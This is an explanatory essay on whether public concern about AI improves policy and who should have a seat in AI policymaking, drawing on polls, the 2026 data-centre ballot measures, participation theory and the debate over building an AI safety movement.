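# Public concern about AI and who should have a seat in AI policy

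## What is in dispute, and the terms needed to follow it

AI policy is the mix of laws, standards, public spending and voluntary agreements that governments use to try to shape how companies build artificial intelligence and how people use it. For most of its short history it was a matter for specialists. But in the US midterm elections of November 2026, candidates for senator and governor made the data centres that AI runs on a central part of their campaigns, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026).

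That change has led people who want good governance of advanced AI to disagree over two questions. The first is whether public concern makes policy better or worse. Public concern here means worry about AI among people with no professional stake in it, whether they fear extinction, job loss or higher electricity bills. Some people in this debate want more of it, because politicians act on what voters care about. Others expect it to drown out expert advice. The second question is who should have a seat in a policy forum, meaning any body or meeting where people make AI policy or advise on it. Examples include summits, advisory councils, public consultations and lunches such as the one at the White House in September 2026.

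Wariness of public attention to AI and trust in experts are separate opinions, and all four combinations of accepting or rejecting each make sense. Leicht, in *Seductive Salience*, holds both. He argues that once an AI issue becomes a big campaign matter, policy follows the national mood, so advocates should keep work that needs precision out of public view for a while. Campaigners against data centres take the opposite position. The public they speak for is already worried, and they want it involved in decisions. Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) traces their demand for a say in whether the facilities get built at all to decades of Black environmental activism.

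The mixed positions get less attention. Someone can welcome alarm because it forces legislators to act and still want engineers to write the rules, much as public anger after a plane crash can lead to an inquiry run by investigators. Someone else can want a calm public and citizens' assemblies, in which people chosen by lot to mirror the population hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations. An assembly can work without widespread public worry, and a person who distrusts headlines may prefer to rely on a hundred or so people who have had weeks of briefing.

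In practice, public concern about AI and who has influence over AI policy do affect each other. The political scientist Pepper Culpepper studied how companies influence the rules that bind them, and *Business Power and Democratic Politics* (Culpepper, 2012) sums up the finding: "business power goes down as political salience goes up." If that holds for AI, a seat in policymaking gives a company more influence when the public is paying little attention to the issue.

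### From specialist circles to the ballot, 2014–2026

- July 2014: the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence*, a book on the dangers of machines that outthink people.
- January 2015: AI researchers sign an open letter calling for work to keep AI "robust and beneficial".
- November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- May 2023: the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, publishes a one-sentence statement that places the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) counts hundreds of researchers and industry leaders among the signatories, including the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.
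- June 2023: a magazine's editors describe the turn in Asterisk's *Why Worry?* In January they had expected to struggle to interest anyone outside "a small community of professional worriers". Now, they write, "Our moms are scared."
- November 2023: governments meet at Bletchley Park in England for the first AI Safety Summit.
- January to December 2025: President Trump rolls back the Biden administration's AI safety rules on the first day of the new term, publishes an AI Action Plan in July and signs an order in December to restrain state AI laws. Lissner (2026), in *A Populist Backlash Over AI is Brewing in America*, gives these dates and remarks that until recently the debate had belonged to "wonks and technology specialists".
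- April 2026: Port Washington, Wisconsin, passes what Katzenberger (2026), in *Wisconsin city passes nation's first anti-data-center referendum*, reports as the first US referendum of its kind.
- 3 November 2026: voters in ten states decide 41 local measures on data centres and favour new limits or requirements in 40, by the count in National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026).

### Opinion and salience

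Opinion is the side a person takes on an issue, and salience is how much the issue matters to that person compared with other issues. A poll that measures only opinion can find a large majority that politicians have no reason to fear. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports both measures for the same US voters, of whom 27% thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction and 6% put AI among their top two issues.

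*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) found the same gap earlier, in a late-2024 survey of 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Nearly two-thirds of those who had read no political message wanted politicians to intervene on AI and automation, yet the parties hardly mentioned either. The researchers also offered everyone a real petition. About 43% said they would sign one, but only about 3% went to the website and signed. Politicians discount survey answers partly because saying yes to a question takes so little effort.

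Salience also varies between parts of an issue. More than half of voters in November 2026 told CBS News that data centres were a major factor in their vote, though not the most important one. A senator can infer a good deal from this about how voters feel about electricity bills and local planning, but much less about whether the same voters would punish a weak law on AI-assisted bioweapons.

An issue that draws wide public attention also weakens groups other than business. Culpepper later wrote about the "noisy politics" of populist parties, which attack expertise along with the elite. Independent scientists may then lose standing at the same time as lobbyists, and much of the dispute over public concern is about which of them loses more.

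### Who might take a seat

Because voters can remove them, elected officials have an authority that no other participant has, and also an interest in the next election. Their knowledge of AI comes mostly from other people. AI also emerged between elections and cuts across party lines, and officials can misjudge what the public wants on an issue that does either, as Fung (2006) points out in *Varieties of Participation in Complex Governance*.

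Civil servants act on authority that politicians delegate to them. They know procedure and outlast ministers, but they too need outside expertise on a fast-moving technology. Aaronson and Moreno (2025) write in *Lost in Translation* that officials tend to rely on academics and business leaders who have developed AI or invested in it, and these advisers often have a direct interest in how the state regulates it.

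Developers are the companies that build the most capable systems, together with their executives and staff. They know things nobody else can, because they work with a model before anyone outside has seen it. They also have the most money at stake in the rules. They hold no public office, although their decision to release a model can matter as much as a statute. Critics fear that their presence will lead to capture, the bending of policy towards the interests of the industry it is meant to govern. Capture does not require bribery. *Quiet Politics and the power of business* describes how firms gain influence when the public pays little attention, because governments need their expertise to understand complex technical matters.

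Independent specialists have technical or policy expertise in AI and take no pay from developers. Their best-known joint work is the *International AI Safety Report*, which the governments at Bletchley commissioned. According to the second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a member of its advisory panel, and the more than 100 experts who contributed had full control of the content. Independent specialists can only advise. They also have an interest in protecting their reputations, their funding and the cause they have given their careers to. The editors of Asterisk thought it fair to ask whether people who make a living protecting others from AI might exaggerate what it can do.

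Affected groups are organised bodies, such as unions, consumer groups and local communities, that speak for people affected by AI policy. They declare their interest openly. They also bring knowledge that laboratories lack, which Fung illustrates with the philosopher John Dewey's remark that the wearer of a shoe, not the shoemaker, knows best where it pinches. Their mandate comes only from their members. Because a few people with a lot at stake organise more easily than many people with a little at stake, the groups that take part may not represent most of the people a policy affects.

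Citizens chosen by lot start with no special knowledge and no organisation behind them. Their contribution is that they resemble the population, and Fung rates random selection as the best guarantee of this. Nobody voted for them, so they have only the power that officials delegate to them. Advocates hope they add legitimacy, the quality that gives people reason to accept a decision even when they disagree with it.

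### What a seat amounts to

"A seat at the table" can mean being allowed to attend or having a vote. The usual scale for measuring participation comes from the International Association for Public Participation (IAP2), a body for people who run consultations. IAP2 (2018) divides participation into five levels, each with a promise to the public.

| Step | What officials set out to do | What they promise the public |
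|---|---|---|
| Inform | Explain the problem and the options | "We will keep you informed" |
| Consult | Get feedback on analysis, options or decisions | To listen, acknowledge concerns and report what difference the feedback made |
| Involve | Work with the public throughout | To reflect its concerns directly in the options, and report what difference it made |
| Collaborate | Share every part of the decision, including the choice of a preferred option | To build in its advice "to the maximum extent possible" |
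| Empower | Leave the final decision to the public | "We will implement what you decide" |

The *International AI Safety Report* belongs on the first step. It is mainly for policymakers, but anyone can read it, and it presents evidence without recommending specific policies (Australian Government, *International AI safety report 2026*, 2026).

Most formal public input on AI has stopped at consultation. Aaronson and Moreno used the IAP2 scale of public participation to grade three national exercises. A US agency asked for views on openly released AI models in early 2024 and received 326 comments. Australia drew 510 submissions in 2023, and Colombia drew 73. The researchers judged that all three governments informed and consulted the public, but none reached the next level, "involve". Read strictly, IAP2's promises would rule out even "consult" for the United States and Colombia, since neither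 showed what difference the comments had made. Colombia published its final plan six days after comments closed, with the structure and content of the draft intact. Australia did report back, and its response to the comments included a temporary group of experts.

Firm AI examples of the next two steps are hard to find. Brazil's AI bill comes nearest to involving people. A commission spent more than 240 days on meetings, seminars and public hearings, a Senate committee later incorporated 85 amendments, and the Senate passed the text in December 2024. But *Democratizing AI Governance* (Ter-Minassian, 2025) could not establish how far the public's contributions had shaped it. The closest model for collaboration comes from outside AI. In the French climate convention of 2019, 150 citizens chosen by lot drew up 149 proposals. The president had promised to pass them on "without a filter", but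 the government then weakened several of the main ones. *Voices in the Loop* (2026), a survey of 131 participatory AI projects, many of them far smaller than a national law, classes only three as co-governance.

Empowerment, surprisingly, is easier to find. In June 2026 Monterey Park, a city in southern California, voted by 10,321 to 1,362 to ban data centres, and Fox Business' *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure* adds that only another vote can lift the ban. More than half of the November measures began with citizens' initiatives, according to Capital B, though many were milder than a ban. The National Law Review describes several that apply only to data centres above a set size, such as 25 megawatts, or for a limited time, such as 180 days. These votes give residents real but narrow power, since they decide what can be built locally but not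 what developers may train elsewhere.

A higher step on the scale is not always better, because sometimes consultation gives people the right amount of influence. Fung made this criticism of an older "ladder" of participation, which confused how much influence people have with how much they should have. The scale also doesn't show who takes part. A government can consult a cross-section of the country or, as in Colombia, a group in which academics supplied more than half of the replies.

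### Questions of fact and questions of value

Whether a model can help a novice make a dangerous pathogen is a question of fact, to be answered with evidence from tests rather than by a vote. How much of that risk a society should accept for faster medical research is a question of values, and machine learning experts have no special right to decide it.

Older industries express the value judgement as a number. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. At that rate, a fleet flying ten million hours a year would average one such failure per century. The British nuclear industry treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year as "unacceptable" and one below 1 in a million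 as "broadly acceptable". Engineers can estimate whether a design meets a limit, but they can't calculate whether the limit should be one in a billion or one in a hundred million.

Frontier AI has no agreed equivalent. Developers mostly rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which extra safeguards apply. Ziosi and colleagues object that these thresholds are used as a proxy for risk but don't state how likely or severe the harm would be, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell how much risk a company has accepted. Companies may also have decided this without consulting anyone else. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) checks whether developers consult the public or regulators about tolerable risk, and at least one framework scored zero. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that industry should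 not decide alone what risk is tolerable, and cites a survey in which 51–78% of AI experts wanted third parties to set the thresholds. "Third parties" could mean a regulator, a panel of scientists or an assembly.

This suggests a division of labour in which specialists establish the facts and the public, directly or through its representatives, decides how much risk is acceptable. It is a good first approximation, and it rules out some bad arguments on both sides. Ter-Minassian, citing the philosopher Étienne Klein, points out that science does not proceed by majority vote. That is a reason to keep votes out of establishing the facts, but not out of deciding acceptable risk. In practice the two jobs overlap, because nurses and warehouse workers know facts about how a system behaves during a shift that its builders may never see.

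Technical methods can also contain value judgements that are easy to miss. Many developers now report marginal risk, the danger a model adds compared with some baseline. Ziosi and colleagues found that one company uses human performance as the baseline, another uses its own previous model, and a third uses a competitor's model. If every company compares its model with the latest release, each increase in risk can look small while the total keeps rising. The choice of baseline strongly influences how much risk everyone else lives with, even though it looks like an engineering decision.

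## The case for welcoming public concern

Much of the argument for giving the public a say over AI comes from older disputes about toxic waste and nuclear power. In a much-cited 1990 article, Daniel Fiorino, who worked on policy at the US Environmental Protection Agency, gave three reasons for involving lay people in decisions about risk. The normative reason is that people in a democracy have a right to a say in the risks they bear. The instrumental reason is that people accept decisions more readily when they helped to make them, and the results are better. The substantive reason, as Kiss (2014) summarises it in *Why Should the Public Participate in Environmental Decision-Making?*, is that lay judgements about risk are as sound as those of experts, and sometimes sounder, because specialists have blind spots.

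### Fiorino's reasons applied to AI

The right to a say is easy to apply to a waste incinerator, because it is clear who lives downwind. With advanced AI, the people affected are everybody. If the researchers who fear extinction are right, a nurse in Nairobi bears the same risk as a programmer in San Francisco, and neither can move away from it. That makes the claim to a say stronger than it was for incinerators but harder to honour, since the nurse has no vote in the country where most of the leading developers are based. Kiss raises a similar problem about environmental decisions that affect future generations. A national campaign can't speak for people abroad or for future generations, but a national electorate is still much closer to the set of people at risk than the staff of a few companies are.

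There is some evidence for the instrumental reason. In *Environmental Risk and Democratic Process*, Fiorino collected studies of how Americans reacted to plans for hazardous waste sites. In five Massachusetts towns, offers of compensation hardly changed people's willingness to accept a facility. A proposal to let local officials and citizens carry out regular safety inspections had the largest effect. Wyoming residents also cared less about compensation than about good information and a chance to take part in the decision. Companies that build data centres still tend to start by promising economic benefits. In Doña Ana County, New Mexico, residents received flyers promising well-paid careers and hundreds of millions of dollars in investment in return for approving a data centre called Project Jupiter.

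For AI models, the closest equivalent to the Massachusetts inspections would be a right for outsiders to test a system before its release. But the Massachusetts and Wyoming surveys measured acceptance, not safety, and a site with a popular inspection board can still be badly run.

The philosopher Heather Douglas offers an argument for the substantive reason that doesn't depend on lay people knowing any machine learning. This matters because that reason sounds weakest for AI, where the technical gap between specialists and everyone else is so wide. Suppose evaluators test whether a model could help a novice make a pathogen, and the result is borderline. If they wrongly call the model safe, people may die. If they wrongly call it dangerous, medical researchers lose a useful tool for months. Statistics can help estimate how likely each mistake is, but can't determine which one to take more care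 to avoid, and the evaluators have to choose before they can report anything. *Inserting the Public into Science* (Douglas, 2005) argues that the values behind such choices should reflect the public's, so citizens should help steer technical studies while they are under way. Citizens can also widen the question a study asks and supply knowledge of local conditions. Of the three attempts at this that Douglas examines, two went well, including one on the oil trade at Valdez, Alaska, and the third was less successful.

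These three grounds don't settle the matter, because opponents of participation can argue on them too, as Webler and Tuler (1998) point out in *How To Do Environmental Decision Making*. An opponent might say that the people who turn up represent nobody, that hearings cause delay, or that lay people get the facts wrong. Fiorino's reasons also support participation whether or not the participants are worried. Concern matters in practice because taking part takes up evenings, and people who aren't worried mostly stay at home. But relying on concern to bring people in also skews who takes part. Fiorino saw this in American practice, which drew in those with the most to lose or the strongest feelings.

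### Lawmakers and voters

The political argument for public concern is that politicians attend to issues that could lose them their seats. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) warn in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that elites and institutions settle the outcome while an issue has as little salience as AI. In the United States, the industry's allies have organised for that contest among elites. Leading the Future, a network of political funds, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers such as the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, according to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*. Independent specialists can't outspend these funds, but voters could overcome their influence at elections if they cared enough about AI.

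The best-known study of American policymaking gives cynics some support. The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page looked at nearly 1,800 policy questions over two decades and found that the preferences of average citizens had almost no independent effect on what the government did. Advocates of mobilising the public respond, in line with Culpepper's finding, that this describes politics when few people are paying attention. That response is only partly convincing, because the questions came from national opinion polls and were hardly obscure.

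In October 2025, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic, made the political argument for welcoming public concern to an audience of AI insiders. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, Clark (2025) says the debate about AI is moving from elites to the public, where far more drastic policy changes become possible. He expects some kind of crisis, and thinks a public crisis gives policymakers "air cover for more ambitious things". He wants people in his field to spend less time explaining bioweapons and self-improving AI and more time listening to labour groups and religious leaders. He also says people anxious about employment should force companies like his to share economic data, and people anxious about misaligned systems, whose goals differ from what their makers intended, should force the companies to publish details about the problem.

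Executives rarely ask for this. But Clark offers only monitoring and disclosure, and a company could comply with all of it and still release its next model on schedule. A listener who took his fears as seriously as he does might reasonably ask for more.

### From dislike to restraint

Many steps separate a worried voter from a change in how a company trains its models. Advocates of harnessing anti-AI sentiment have described three mechanisms that could connect the two: cultural permission, corporate lip service and political friction.

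Cultural permission means that people who already have leverage find it easier to use when the public is on their side. At the start of the twentieth century, American journalists sensed resentment of the big trusts and wrote exposés because they sold papers. The exposés made readers angrier, which made sharper exposés possible. President Theodore Roosevelt could then move against the trusts with public support. In AI, the person with leverage might be an engineer deciding whether to leak a test result that a company has hidden. Public support may not be necessary here, because the engineer may care more about what colleagues think. When advocates point to people who took a stand at OpenAI, they credit the small AI safety community, which would have existed without widespread public concern. The newspaper cycle has a different weakness because it works just as well for false stories that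 sell.

Companies also try to please the public, at first with words. BP rebranded itself "Beyond Petroleum" around 2001, and ExxonMobil published reports on climate risk in 2018 after years of resistance. Advocates accept that much of this was public relations. But they argue that executives who keep making a promise find it awkward to do the opposite, and that activists, investors and regulators can hold them to it. They also argue that BP was never going to close, so the realistic alternative to the slogan was no change at all. The alternative may instead have been a law, since a slogan can satisfy people who would otherwise have pressed for one. And ExxonMobil gave way to its investors, who have a vote on how the company is run, which people who use an AI system or live beside a data centre do not have.

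Friction had the most evidence behind it by the end of 2026. Public opposition stops things more easily than it starts them. It helped defeat both the repeal of Obamacare (the 2010 US health insurance law) and the extension of the Keystone XL oil pipeline. Opposition can work even when a particular measure fails, because a company facing a hostile public may spend more on safety to avoid a scandal that the next ambitious state senator or attorney general could use against it. The 40 local votes for limits on data centres in November 2026 are an example of this friction.

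For advanced AI, though, this strength is also a serious limitation. Most places have no compulsory safety testing and no inspectorate, and public opposition is poor at creating them. Opposition also delays careful and careless developers alike, and only where the public is hostile. In a 2024 Ipsos poll, 80% of Chinese respondents said that products using AI excited them, compared with 34% of Americans.

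### Everyday harms or extinction

People who think concern is useful disagree sharply about which concern to encourage. Trippenbach and colleagues, some of whom work for the Seismic Foundation, a group that tries to raise public awareness of AI risks, argue for focusing on everyday harms. They expect talk of extinction to fail because people shut out reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to engage with events unlike anything in their own lives. By contrast, a parent can easily imagine losing a child who had confided in a chatbot. Searches for "AI suicide" jumped in August 2025 when the press reported the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, and searches for "AI regulation" rose with them. Searches for regulation had stayed near zero after the 2023 extinction statement and the Bletchley summit. But searches follow headlines, and the researchers concede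 that they have no direct experiment showing that these psychological effects shape how people respond to AI.

Their main survey, in June 2025, covered about 2,000 people in each of five countries: the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Some 60% worried about what AI would do to relationships and 57% about jobs. Only 31% were confident that it would benefit humanity, and women and people on lower incomes were the most concerned. The researchers see these worries as part of a wider grievance, in which people who feel that the economy works against them see AI as another way it does so.

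To find the people likeliest to act, they asked fifteen questions that placed respondents between two opposed statements, then used a clustering method to sort the answers into twenty groups. They recommend starting with two of these:

- **Tech-Positive Urbanites**, an estimated 20.2 million people across the five countries, use AI avidly and mostly have mid-level office jobs. They are twice as likely as the average respondent to think AI could soon do almost everything in their job.
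- **World Guardians**, an estimated 31.2 million, are older, better off and socially progressive. They worry less about their own work than about future generations, and 60% of them think there is too little regulation.

Both groups follow the news closely and take part in politics more than most people do, so they are hardly ignorant, but they don't represent the country as a whole. A movement built on them would have the skew that Fiorino criticized, and the poorer people who worry most about AI would again have others speaking for them.

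In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In each of 15 rounds, respondents saw four messages and picked the ones that most and least motivated them to take action, such as signing a petition. Messages about jobs did best, those about children also did well, and those about existential risk came last. Even among 18- to 24-year-olds, existential risk ranked fourth of the six themes.

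The method only ranks messages against each other. Each screen produces one best pick and one worst pick, so if a message's score is its best picks minus its worst picks, the scores across all the screens add up to zero. Some theme has to finish last, even if every message would have motivated people to collect signatures. The test therefore can't show whether talk of extinction doesn't move people at all or moves them only slightly less than talk of jobs. The winning theme, jobs, has its own problem. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about their work but tended to see retraining as their own responsibility and rarely connected it with politics.

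Later evidence from Britain supports part of the finding. In March 2026 Social Change Lab, a research group that studies protest movements, ran a randomised trial in which 3,467 adults read about different harms from AI. On an index of willingness to act, environmental harm scored 100, job loss 58 and extinction 14. Extinction also mobilised people least in the American study, but the two studies differ on what mobilised people most, partly because the American participants weren't shown an environmental message. Participation in campaigns follows a similar pattern. PauseAI, which campaigns on extinction risk, drew about 300 people to its largest protest, in London in February 2026. A petition against one data centre in a small Pennsylvania town collected more than 1,800 signatures and ended the project, though signing a petition is easier than marching.

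Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), take the opposite approach. They called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares urges people, including those who work in AI policy, to say what they believe "loudly and often". He argues that listeners take their cue from the speaker, so someone who treats extinction as an obvious and serious threat is more likely to get a serious hearing than someone who mentions it as though it were embarrassing. He also suspects that many advocates mistake their own discomfort for evidence of how an audience would react, and that people grow suspicious when a speaker talks about something other than the main worry.

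The message tests don't refute Soares, because survey respondents read the messages as text and couldn't pick up on a speaker's confidence. Lawmakers are also a different audience from survey respondents. ControlAI, a campaign group with three full-time staff, talked about catastrophic risk and persuaded more than a hundred British parliamentarians to back AI safety measures. An argument that fails on a placard can succeed in a meeting, where the listener can ask questions. Campaigners also don't have to choose between the two messages, since Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found in experiments that reading about existential risk did not reduce people's concern about immediate harms.

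The everyday-harms strategy also requires that laws passed because of chatbots or jobs help protect against catastrophe. Trippenbach and colleagues think they can. A law prompted by teenage suicides might require tests before release, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers. An agency that learned to enforce those rules on companion chatbots would have some of the staff and powers it needed to regulate more dangerous systems. Britain's Online Safety Act is an encouraging precedent. It grew partly out of the campaign that followed the death of 14-year-old Molly Russell, which a coroner linked to harmful online content. The Act put broad duties on platforms, and the government has since extended it to AI chatbots.

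But Trippenbach and colleagues rightly call the step contingent. They warn that a campaign could stall at age limits or symbolic bans, which calm the public without building any capacity to govern AI. A regulator can check users' ages without employing anyone who knows how to test a model for dangerous abilities.

### Consent as a condition

One campaign united both kinds of worry behind a single demand. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit, published its Statement on Superintelligence (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 22 October 2025). The signatories want a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks, until there is broad scientific consensus that developers will do so "safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety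 Newsletter 65* describes the signatories as the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. They range from Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, to Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. The Future of Life Institute has counted 71,390 signatures.

Because the statement requires both conditions, it gives the public a veto that the scientists can't override. Even if researchers agreed that superintelligence was safe, people who believed them could still refuse it because they preferred to keep human affairs in human hands. This is the strongest form of Fiorino's right to a say. Not all the signatories read the statement this strongly. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, quoted in Hardin (2026), *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, calls it "simply a proposal to require adequate safety measures",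 which leaves out the public's veto.

The statement does not define buy-in, which could mean a poll, a referendum or a legislative vote, in one country or in all of them. The institute released a US poll with the statement, in which 64% thought developers should not build superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, and 73% wanted robust regulation. Only 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, claimed on this basis that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". That figure counts everyone who did not back the status quo, however mild the change they wanted, so 64% is the better measure of support for the statement.

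Kris Rose, who works at IBM and previously helped run public consultations on technology at Meta, describes two crises in *Toward Representative AI Governance* (2026). One is anxiety about AI, and the other is distrust of the governments and companies that manage it. He thinks officials can use the anxiety to address the distrust. Public worries show which problems matter most to people, so he would let the public set priorities as well as values. Experts could then do the technical work without "constantly fighting political fires".

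Rose cites Taiwan as evidence that this restores trust. Citizens' trust there increased from 9% in 2014 to 70% in 2020, alongside a programme of digital consultation. The same period included a change of governing party and a widely admired response to the pandemic, so consultation can account for only part of the increase. Rose also expects participation to ease anxiety and boost adoption of AI. It may do both, but organisers who hope for wider adoption will be in an awkward position if the public considers the question and says no, and under the Statement on Superintelligence that answer would be binding.

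### Whether the concern is too shallow to use

Critics of movement-building, including Leicht, expect simplistic slogans to dominate any mass campaign on AI. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who moved into AI safety, told Transformer that in an alliance with general anti-AI groups, people with a "really bad and possibly counterproductive understanding" would overwhelm the specialists. His example was data centres' water use, where the two sides disagree even about the facts.

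Cathy Rogers, a research consultant with Social Change Lab, replied that many people on the technical and policy side underestimate how well the public can follow complex subjects. The participation theorists Fiorino's article draws on go further. They blame low public knowledge on institutions that never asked people to contribute, and they expect competence to grow with practice. If they are right, excluding people until they know more would prevent them from learning.

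Campaigners respond to the fear of redirection by asking supporters to agree on the demand, whatever their motive. Felix de Simone, an organiser at PauseAI US, said that the group welcomes people with any worry about AI provided they agree with its proposed solutions. Someone with a mistaken view of water use can support a pause in AI development as firmly as someone who fears extinction. This coalition is fragile, however, because companies can address particular worries. If a company recycles a data centre's water or pays for its neighbours' electricity, supporters who joined over those issues lose their reason to belong, while those who fear extinction are unaffected. Advocates of harnessing anti-AI sentiment admit that they don't know which messages will backfire.

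Rogers gave more weight to the objection that public involvement will split the issue along party lines. De Simone agreed that this had happened to climate change in the United States and said campaigners must avoid it "at all costs". Bannon and Rice both signed the same statement, which shows that AI hadn't split along party lines by late 2025.

Movements also attract people who go further than the organisers want. OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices in November 2025 after an alleged threat from an activist who reportedly belonged to the group Stop AI. Both Stop AI and PauseAI condemned violence. Rogers thinks a radical fringe can help or harm a movement. Insulate Britain blocked major roads and made itself unpopular, but it drew attention to home insulation, and more moderate groups then won policy changes. She warned that violence can bring a whole movement down.

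Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI UK, is encouraged by the British campaign against the slave trade, which turned the public against a trade deeply embedded in the economy. The campaign's founders formed their committee in 1787, Parliament banned the trade in 1807, and slavery itself lasted another three decades. But many of the people who most want to rouse the public about AI believe they have only a few years.

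## The case that mass alarm harms policy and specialists should lead

Some people who believe they have only a few years to act want to pay organisers to build a movement, because they can't wait for one to grow by itself. In September 2025 the policy commentator Anton Leicht, in *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement*, urged funders of AI safety work to avoid any involvement. He accepts ordinary people taking up the issue on their own, but objects to professionals trying to produce that engagement, because he expects their efforts to damage both existing public support and the experts' standing.

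### What could go wrong with a movement

Leicht argues that nobody yet knows which laws would make advanced AI safe, so the useful requests keep changing. Campaigners might once have asked for a pause at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in 2023, or for special rules on any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. By 2025 companies had surpassed GPT-4 and were also getting better results by letting a finished model compute for longer on each question, which a limit on training doesn't cover. A few specialists can quickly drop an outdated request, but people who joined a movement because of that request can feel betrayed when the goal changes.

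Leicht's example is the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union, which united people with very different grievances behind one policy but couldn't move them to another. The example is awkward because populist movements can evidently survive a change of demand. UKIP, the party that had pressed for the referendum, faded, but by the time Leicht wrote, its former leader Nigel Farage was ahead in the polls with a new party and many of the same complaints. That doesn't mean a movement's new demands will be good ones. Leicht also thought AI safety had no goal as big as leaving the EU, but the Statement on Superintelligence provided one a month later.

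Supporters of a mass movement say it does not have to get the details right. They want it to make strict regulation politically possible and leave the drafting to specialists. They cite SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to disclose safety plans, undergo yearly outside audits and protect whistleblowers. It was the kind of moderate measure that specialists favour. Leading AI companies fought it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

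Leicht's next point, that supporters of AI campaigns can't see whether extinction has become less likely, is harder to answer. Everyone can see whether fewer people die on the roads, so road-safety campaigners can move from seat belts to car design to speed limits without losing their supporters. Some apparent victories on AI may even make things worse. If protests persuade a company to stop releasing its strongest models, it may keep using them internally, where outsiders can't examine them. Campaigners can count lost jobs or deaths linked to chatbots, but those figures could improve while the larger danger grew. However, specialists have no agreed measure of the risk either, so a small expert group can also go off course for years without data that would reveal it.

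Other causes can easily take over a movement that can't measure its progress. Leicht expects many people to join because they dislike big companies or worry about jobs, bias or the environment, and he thinks these concerns would gradually set the movement's direction because they lead to simpler demands. Politicians could then easily satisfy the public's demand for regulation, since many AI laws would meet it without making a catastrophe less likely.

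Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, published in April 2026, replies to him by name ("normies" being people outside the field). Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told the magazine that Congress will legislate on AI one way or another, and that whichever constituencies organise will shape the result. Extinction comes last among the public's worries about AI, so it may need a coalition to get onto the agenda at all. McCoy sees job losses, surveillance and data centres as results of the same problem, the unaccountable power of a few investors and executives.

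This shows that people worried about extinction need allies, but it doesn't show that other groups need their support. In March 2026, a protest against the AI race outside Anthropic's San Francisco office drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. A group that small joins a coalition as the junior partner, and its demands are likely to be dropped first when a bill has to be narrowed.

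Leicht also fears that organisers would spoil the support that already exists. In his account, the Senate voted 99–1 in July 2025 to drop a ban on state AI laws because senators took the opposition to be genuine. A politician who hears from 5,000 angry people treats them as a sign of how many others feel the same, rather than as 5,000 votes to win.

A legislator learns less from a flood of angry calls if the anger might be manufactured. Suppose, using invented numbers, that she first thinks it equally likely that her state does or doesn't care about AI. She puts the chance of a flood of calls at 80% if it does and 10% if it doesn't. When the calls come, she should be 89% sure that the state cares (0.8 ÷ 0.9). If she then learns that paid organisers had raised the chance of a flood in a state that didn't care to 60%, her confidence should fall to 57% (0.8 ÷ 1.4).

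The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen has made the accusation Leicht predicted, dismissing efforts to publicise AI risk as "propaganda" funded by "unaccountable dark money", Transformer reports. But opponents would probably have said this anyway, and the industry's own political network claims to have raised $140 million. Unions and churches pay organisers too, and politicians don't ignore them. The local votes on data centres in November 2026 also weaken the objection on that issue, because votes are much harder to manufacture than telephone calls.

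Radicals can also discredit moderates by association. Few outsiders know the arguments for AI safety, so whatever attracts the most attention will define the field for them. Leicht accepts that a radical fringe can help moderates, but only if people can tell the two apart. He doubts they could here, because the same funders may well support both. The Center for AI Safety faced this problem after it hired John Sherman to direct its public engagement. They parted ways a little over two weeks later, when recordings surfaced of Sherman saying on a podcast that people ought to respond to the AI race by burning down the laboratories. Sherman said he regretted the wording.

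Transformer draws a different lesson from the April 2026 attacks on the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, arguing that organised politics gives angry people something better to do. Transformer also questions how good a reputation the experts have to lose. About two years before the attacks, a survey asked 17 prominent AI safety experts about their field's mistakes, and they complained most about insularity and overly theoretical arguments. Richard Ngo, a researcher who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, said that outsiders struggle to trust stated motives that so often lead to the same results as deliberate power-seeking.

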